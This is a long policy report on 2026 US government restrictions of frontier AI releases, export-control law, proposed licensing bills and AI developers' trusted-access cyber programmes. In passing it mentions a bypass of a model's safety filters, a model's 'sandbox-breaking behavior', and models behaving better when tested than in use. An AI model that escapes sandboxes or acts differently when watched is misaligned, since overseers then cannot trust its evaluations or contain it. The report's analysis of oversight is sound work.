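On 24 June, while both Anthropic models were still off, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The Information reported both statements. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20.

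The memo describes a veto, but OpenAI's public account was milder. Its launch post of 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, mentions trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. OpenAI also objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. It said it was going along with the request because this looked like the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

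The model had not reached the highest level of cyber danger on OpenAI's scale. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still gave its uncertainty about the model as one reason for a phased release, so it might have started with a limited group anyway. It is hard to say how much difference the government's request made.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the models further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, after 13 days. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a White House official as saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies.

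This was probably correct as a matter of law, since nobody has identified a rule that OpenAI would have broken by launching to everyone on 26 June. It is harder to accept as a description of what happened, because on the day of the release Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, though he did not say what they were. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) also reports that he approves of government testing provided that it is "understandable, fair and quick".

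### Was the order to Anthropic lawful?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Commerce Department's regulations under it. These let officials tell a company, in a private "is informed" letter, that a certain transaction now needs a licence. The department does not have to first publish a draft rule for comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never one as broad as this. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department about what the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called a significant new application of its powers.

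Lutnick cited a regulation that covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technology that is essential to national security.

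Using a model may not even count as receiving an export. When a user in Paris asks Fable a question, the user receives text, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The regulations count a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the department decided in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

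The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so it cannot easily deny that access gives something away. But the Harvard essay has a good counterexample. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow copying should make access to a chatbot an export.

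Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible. In his view it depends on what the government was trying to control:

- *The weights.* These are clearly technology. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly keep foreign employees from their work, including people who might have fixed the bypass.
- *Dangerous answers.* The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. A ban on all answers to foreigners would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and that was the fact in dispute.
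- *All remote use.* Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend it to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already reached that far.

In 2025 the administration had rescinded a rule that would have been a better tool. Besides setting chip quotas, the rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items. The president's emergency sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

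Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to. He explained that ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, while "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). A request to export one batch of equipment may therefore get more scrutiny inside the government than a letter that makes a product unavailable worldwide.

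A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Did a voluntary scheme become a licence?

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that it set up a licensing regime that was voluntary only in name. On 26 June, with Fable off the market and GPT-5.6 limited to a few customers, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had been proved right. He added that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He believed that even the administration did not know which safeguards would satisfy it for a model as capable as Mythos.

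Kessler's testimony was the best support for Ball's argument. A congressman asked why the next developer would come forward if the scheme was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the procedure in the June order. A developer can still refuse after hearing this, but it has to allow for the risk that the bureau will use those tools.

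A hypothetical calculation shows how small that risk can be and still persuade developers to cooperate. Suppose cooperating delays a launch by 13 days, as it did for OpenAI, and refusing creates some chance of losing the model for 19 days after launch, as Anthropic did. If a day of delay and a day of shutdown do equal harm to the developer, cooperating is the better choice only when the chance of a shutdown exceeds 13/19, or 68%. But a shutdown also breaks products that customers have already built on the model. If a day of shutdown does five times as much harm as a day of delay, the threshold falls to 13/95, or about 14%. Officials would then have to send such a letter only occasionally to get most developers to cooperate.

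Ball's account fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 is close to what he describes, an informal licence that OpenAI accepted to avoid something worse. Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement, but it came from the 2018 Act, which officials could have used even if Trump had never signed the June order. Anthropic says it worked with officials and outside testers for weeks before launch to look for holes in Fable's safeguards. Commerce restricted the model anyway, so cooperating with a voluntary review does not guarantee that a developer's model will stay on sale.

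Anthropic largely accepted that the government should have the power to block models. Earlier in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Members of both parties made similar complaints at the July hearing. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to policy made through private letters to single companies, and the Republican Keith Self questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement before examining the bureau's policies. Kessler expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

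### Were these bans in disguise?

The five tests for a disguised ban give different results for the two companies.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could a willing company comply and carry on? | Not at first, because it could not sort users by nationality | Yes, with a few customers |
| Were the criteria public? | No | No |
| Was there a deadline? | No, the rule ran "until further notice" | No, though OpenAI expected weeks |
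| Did anyone get through? | Listed organisations after 14 days, for Mythos only; Fable's users after 19 | About 20 partners at once, everyone after 13 days |
| Was the authority content with that? | Apparently, since Lutnick announced the approval himself | Apparently, since officials raised no objection to the wide release |

For two weeks the order to Anthropic worked as a complete ban, even though Lutnick had written it as a licence for foreigners. It's unclear whether he foresaw this. He kept the ban on Fable after learning its effect, but he also negotiated an end to it. A government that wanted the model gone for good would have had no reason to negotiate, so the order is most fairly described as a temporary halt. The government rationed GPT-5.6 for 13 days but never banned it, and officials decided who got the roughly 20 places.

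Both cases fail the tests on criteria and deadlines, and those failures matter more to the next developer than the fact that both cases ended well. Lutnick could have kept the same letter in force for a year. Nobody outside the government could have said which condition Anthropic had failed to meet.

### What became of the review framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not release the document, the measures it would use in testing or the starting date. The text was still secret on 10 September, according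 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By then a coalition from the left and the right was demanding that the administration publish its review framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while the administration had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Small developers therefore had little way to prepare for the review.

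The administration then changed direction. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on what he called self-policing, in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an internal team to check the controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this with the government scrutiny planned in June. The accord extends beyond the June order to biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems, but the companies choose their own auditors. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

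The testing centre, which had examined both companies' models in the summer, grew weaker during the autumn. It got a new name to match the president's preferred term, "super intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report to it informally. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money.

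On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies aim to each have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date.

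## How would a licence for AI developers work?

A licence for AI developers would put into law what officials improvised in June 2026. Developers would know in advance which models need permission, what evidence to submit, who decides and how to appeal. China has run a registration scheme for public AI services since 2023, and by December 2026 American politicians, campaigners and Anthropic had proposed several designs for a licence. Some would make a developer wait for permission, while others would let it go ahead unless somebody steps in.

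### Why not wait and sue?

The main alternative is liability, under which a developer may release what it likes but has to pay for any harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that expects to pay for every accident will take any precaution that costs less than the damages it saves, so nobody has to tell it which precautions to take. But if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, liability gives it too little reason to take precautions, because it could not pay for the rest.

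In the earlier example, a company owns $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. If $3 billion of extra testing halved that chance, it would save other people $10 billion on average. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it owns, a twentieth of the harm, so the testing would cut its own expected bill only from $1 billion to $500 million. That saving is less than the testing costs, so the company has no financial reason to do it.

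Shavell's other reason for acting beforehand is that some people who cause harm are never sued. After an epidemic, the victims might be unable to show that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

Shavell also gave two reasons for preferring liability. Companies usually know more than officials about the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them. Courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to examine harmless products too. He thought that a mixture of the two would often work best. For frontier models, the possibility of harm too large to pay for is a strong argument for some control in advance, but it does not show that officials would judge the models well.

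### From application to appeal

Every licensing scheme needs a rule for which developers have to apply. A FLOP threshold is convenient because a company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. Revenue and spending thresholds spare small companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combines both. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have taken in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

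Somebody also has to update the trigger, since a fixed number of FLOP gradually catches the wrong models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a small, efficient model would stay exempt however dangerous it was. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of a new department would set a rolling threshold, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. That is the quickest way to keep up with the technology, but it gives one person great power over who needs a permit.

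The developer then applies and submits evidence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, shows how this could work for Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Applicants might have to show that they can protect the model from theft, that experts have tried hard to make it misbehave, and that somebody will monitor its use. Smith argues that requiring a licence only at release would miss some risks, such as a rival country stealing the model during training.

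Regulators may want more than a written report. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the code, the training data and even the weights. Its testers could then study the model without relying on the developer's account, but a spy could also steal the department's copy.

The regulator then decides whether to grant the licence. If it has too few staff to answer every application, the licence can become a formality or something close to a ban, depending on whether an unanswered application counts as approved. Suppose developers submit ten models a year and the regulator has the staff to examine six. If approval is automatic when the regulator does not answer, four models a year go on sale unexamined. Otherwise they wait, and the queue grows by four every year.

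The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that would let developers release a frontier model if the Commerce Department's testing centre missed its deadline for evaluating it. The centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block one. The institute points out that this requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to evaluate models on time. On its present budget, the centre would probably miss many deadlines. A compromise would be to let the regulator extend the deadline once, provided it published its reasons.

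A licence normally comes with conditions, such as keeping the weights secure and reporting accidents. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such duties depend on definitions, which can take a long time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report.

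The licence conditions also have to allow for updates. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would grant automatic approval to an application that closely resembles one already licensed and adds no significant capability. Without some rule like this, every small update would have to wait for review.

Finally, the regulator needs a way to withdraw permission, and the developer needs a way to contest the decision. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules, though they cover orders to stop work rather than the withdrawal of a licence. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop training, selling or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The secretary would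 normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too close to wait.

The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The government would bear the burden of proof. A final order could follow and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

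Courts could review a final order, but before then they could hear only constitutional challenges. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. The hearing is a weaker check than a court, because the official who issued the order also decides whether it was justified.

CNA reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so this need not cause much delay. The requirement would mainly make officials convince an independent judge before customers lose the model.

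### Who would have to wait for a yes?

In the table below, silence means yes if a developer that has met its own duties can go ahead without an official's approval.

| Design | Trigger | Duties before release | Silence means | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 FLOP | Join federal testing and hand over requested material | Yes | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
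| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP for training, 10^17 FLOP per second for data centres | Up to three licences | No, except for near-copies | Proposal, not a bill |
| Jayapal's charters | Being an "AI company", not yet defined | A charter, plus approval of each high-risk system | No | Framework, not a bill |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Set by the head of a new department | A permit, once an initial pause ends | No | Announced in September 2026 |
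| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP, with tiers by revenue and spending | Public report; registration and safety plan for large developers; outside verifier for the largest | Yes | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research a year | Tests, public reports, outside evaluation | Yes | Private draft shown to Congress |
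| China's registration | Public services that could sway opinion | Security assessment and filing | No | In force since August 2023 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would forbid anyone to release a covered model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. But officials would have no power to fail a model, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that had done badly in every test.

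Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become active regulation. The sponsors clearly have this possibility in mind, because the bill would require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no new money for any of this.

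The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also let developers go ahead by default. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but registration only requires filing a statement about its owners and contacts and paying a fee. *Congress moves at tech pace* fairly describes the Act as a "visibility bill" with strong enforcement powers.

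Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold of harm but a shorter list of dangers. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft that a model commits without real human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on the scale the draft requires. A judge could act on a foreseeable, imminent risk of such harm, but officials would have little experience to help them prove one.

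The FRONTIER Act would also limit improvisation like that of June 2026. It would be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like Lutnick's would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk, but officials could still use export law for other reasons.

ControlAI would make developers wait for permission, and its compute licence would cover even small data centres. A data centre would need one if it had a hundred chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. Running continuously, it would take more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for ControlAI's training licence. The low limit makes it harder to split a large training run among small sites, but the regulator would also have to license many data centres that could never train a frontier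 model by themselves. ControlAI would ban some capabilities outright, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. Read literally, that ban would stop developers from using one model to help build the next.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would license AI companies as well as their riskier products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would deal with smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

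Jayapal compares this to the oversight of national banks, but a specialised official grants bank charters, without a vote of Congress. An official can follow published criteria and a deadline, whereas Congress could leave an application unanswered because of an unrelated dispute, and no court could order it to vote. The plan also goes well beyond safety. For example, it would bar a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and it would put a union representative on its board.

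According to its sponsors' summary, the Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers could then apply for permits. The pause has no fixed end, so it would become a permanent ban if Congress never funded the agency or the Senate never confirmed its head. A deadline for the agency to start accepting applications would remove much of this risk.

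The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover models already on sale. The definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is narrower, because the system must also be able to work autonomously for long stretches and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control.

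China shows that a government can require permission in advance and still allow many services. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The procedure is officially a filing, but in practice a company waits until the regulator is satisfied. The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

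On those numbers, the scheme would pass one of the tests for whether a licence is a disguised ban, because many applicants are approved. But the regulator publishes its approvals and not its refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate the approval rate. The scheme is also largely about content, including political content, so it is little evidence of how well officials could judge whether a model would help to make a biological weapon.

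None of the American bills is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the Act and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would require developers to disclose when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

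CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones close to what the industry already did had become law. The November elections may have changed the odds. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and some of them want a pause on the first day. But they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both houses to override a veto.

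### The model of drug licensing

People who want developers to wait for approval often have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. A drug company must test a new molecule on animals, then on a few healthy volunteers, then on patients. The FDA follows the results and uses them to decide whether the company may continue and, eventually, sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation.

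The regulator's veto affects drug companies long before the decision. Since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need for itself, the company does more testing. It also tries to keep a good reputation with the regulator, because most of its future profit depends on drugs that the same officials have yet to approve. AI developers would probably respond the same way, as they also depend on a stream of new products.

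Carpenter and Ezell think AI fits a drug-approval system badly in several other ways. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, but customers can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to other software. These changes may make it more dangerous, and it is hard to say when the result counts as a new product. A drug that fails its trials mostly goes unused, but thieves can steal and run an AI model that its developer has decided not to release.

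Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for instance, is common enough for researchers to estimate its frequency, and doctors know what it can lead to. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a model will help to start an epidemic. AI testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, as banks did in the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during a test than in use.

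Conditions are hard to enforce even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Banks get much closer attention, and American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the data centres needed are hard to hide. A regulator could therefore find most of the developers who need a licence, at least until training becomes cheap enough for many small laboratories.

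### Do officials know enough to judge?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) questions whether governments have the technical and institutional capacity to run schemes like licensing. A regulator that does not understand the evidence may approve whatever looks thorough, or borrow its standards from the companies it supervises. Smith supports licensing but conceded in January 2024 that the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning and that the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

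Supporters reply that requiring evidence leads companies to produce it. Companies have little reason to pay for better tests if nothing depends on the results, and officials learn by examining applications. The history of drug regulation partly supports this, because the FDA's standards and the methods of pharmacologists developed together. But Carpenter and Ezell also stress how much came from outside the agency. The FDA's idea of testing in phases, for example, owed a lot to cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute. A licence can speed up research into testing but probably cannot replace it.

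The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sensibly provides for gathering test results before Congress decides whether to create a licence, but it would be more convincing if it funded the testers.

The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on outside expertise by licensing private verifiers. The largest developers would each have to hire one, give it access to unredacted records, and receive a report at least every six months. The verifier would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that its models' benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to reward verifiers who are fast and competent, and the threat of losing their licence to keep them rigorous.

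Much depends on that threat, because developers choose and pay their verifiers, so competition could also reward the most lenient. The Act requires verifiers to be independent of the industry. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it passed turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the Act also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. It sets penalties for refusing an assessment or lying about it, but none for failing one, so a developer whose risks outweigh its benefits could carry on unless the danger was imminent.

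### How sure should the regulator be?

A regulator will never be certain that a model is safe, so it needs a standard of proof, and the right standard depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that refusing a safe model would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits, while approving a dangerous one would cause $990 billion of harm. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, approving it costs $990 billion × *p* on average, and refusing it costs $10 billion × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1%, so the regulator should approve the model only if it is at least 99% sure that the model is safe. If a dangerous model would do only $10 billion of harm, being 50% sure would be enough.

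If 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous and the regulator has no further evidence, each model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should refuse them all. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Of the 860 models that pass, only five are dangerous, or about 0.6%, and the regulator can approve them. But if the test caught only half of the dangerous models, 25 of the 880 that passed would be dangerous, or 2.8%. The regulator would still have to refuse every model, so requiring evidence helps only when the tests are good enough.

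Even with the better test, 95 of the 140 models that fail are safe. Developers could truthfully complain that most refusals are mistakes, but the regulator would still be right to refuse these models, because each has a 32% chance of being dangerous. Officials may be stricter than is justified, because the public notices the victims of a bad approval but rarely the people who would have benefited from a product that never went on sale.

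The same calculation shows when it makes sense to let developers release models first and intervene later. If officials could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the harm to $90 billion, the regulator could accept a 10% chance of danger and let all 1,000 models go on sale without a test. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on intervening later. This may work for harm that builds up slowly, such as fraud, but not for an epidemic that has already begun or an open-weight model that nobody can take back.

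## How are the most dangerous capabilities rationed among users?

Developers already ration access to their most dangerous models themselves, without waiting for Congress to decide who may use them. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted-access programmes that let approved users apply a model to advanced hacking work. Everyone else gets a version of the model that blocks such work, or has their request answered by a weaker model. These programmes have grown quickly since April 2026.

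### One model in two forms

Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public, to invited organisations. In April it gave early use to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also included more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million of free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). About 150 more joined in June. Anthropic estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

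Also in June, Anthropic began releasing each new model of this class in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Fable's filters block most biology research, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to test its security). Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's early tests, the new filters were triggered about 55% less often than the previous version's, and the company considers them just as robust.

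A customer who needs more can apply to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or for life sciences. Since October the first has had three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions for each:

- *Defense Access* is open to individuals as well as organisations. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its registration number. Both describe their security work.
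- *Red Team Access* is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission. They need evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and must declare that they run background checks. Each may have up to 75 users.
- *Specialized Access* covers tests on systems like power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier.

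Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team applicants wait longer. It sets no target response time for the top tier.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. In April, when it was still called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. Neither company's current rules give a total number of members.

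Daybreak has had two tiers since August, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. OpenAI requires individuals who want Blue to be adults on a paid plan, to prove their identity and to sign in with a physical security key. Red is only for organisations, which face stronger checks and need a separate approval. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, and warns that buying its services does not guarantee access.

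Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restrictions are tightest on GPT-6 Astra, whose release the company delayed in August because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Ordinary customers and Blue members can use Astra with its standard safeguards, though Blue members get fewer refusals on lesser models such as GPT-6 Sol. Only Red members get fewer refusals on Astra. They can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model OpenAI adapted for security work, but need a further approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

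### Why defenders go first

A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software and prove that it is real can help the bank repair it or help a thief exploit it. Many such flaws are old. Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

If defenders get the model first, they can fix software flaws before attackers have a model as good. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the same reason for giving trusted defenders access to the company's models. The head start is temporary, since Anthropic expected in June that many rivals would have similar models within six to twelve months. Its value therefore depends on how much software defenders fix in that time.

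### What participants found and what they fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had, by their own count, found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

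Later figures are larger but harder to interpret. Some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), which notes that Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. The consultancy Booz Allen claims that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months.

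Anthropic has published better figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to the volunteers and foundations that maintain such software, and they had confirmed fixes for 97, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes, or 12%, but the number of reported flaws with no known fix had risen from 1,499 to 4,458.

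Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day between those dates, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped looking for more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic sent more than half of the reports without an independent check, so some of the reported flaws won't be real. However, users aren't protected until they install the fixes.

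Outsiders could check little of this at first. In June, the security company VulnCheck noted that the count of fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks. The ledger has since become more informative. Anthropic uses it to publish a coded fingerprint of each flaw in advance, so anyone can later confirm that the company hasn't changed the details.

People who can repair software are now in short supply, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code do much better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using an ordinary public model, Opus 4.7. This weakens the case for a long period of exclusive access, since a few more months help only if somebody uses them to write patches. But it doesn't justify giving attackers the model immediately, because they would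 look for the unrepaired flaws.

Mozilla's experience is more encouraging. Its engineer Brian Grinstead reported that "each round has left fewer, subtler bugs to find", although Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many bugs as its predecessor.

### What an identity check can establish

A passport and a selfie show that an applicant is a real person and probably the one in the passport. A company registration or a record of past work shows that an organisation exists and does what it claims. These checks also make users easier to trace after an attack, as Mill intended his register of poison buyers to do, and they let honest professionals through. AppSec Santa (2026), a website on software security, reports that Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher's work in the morning and the company approved the researcher's application that afternoon.

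None of this proves what the applicant intends to do. An employee of a respectable firm may have gambling debts or plan to sell a flaw to the highest bidder. A testing company's client may not own the system it wants tested. Anthropic forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but malicious users can avoid breaking this rule by not stating their intent.

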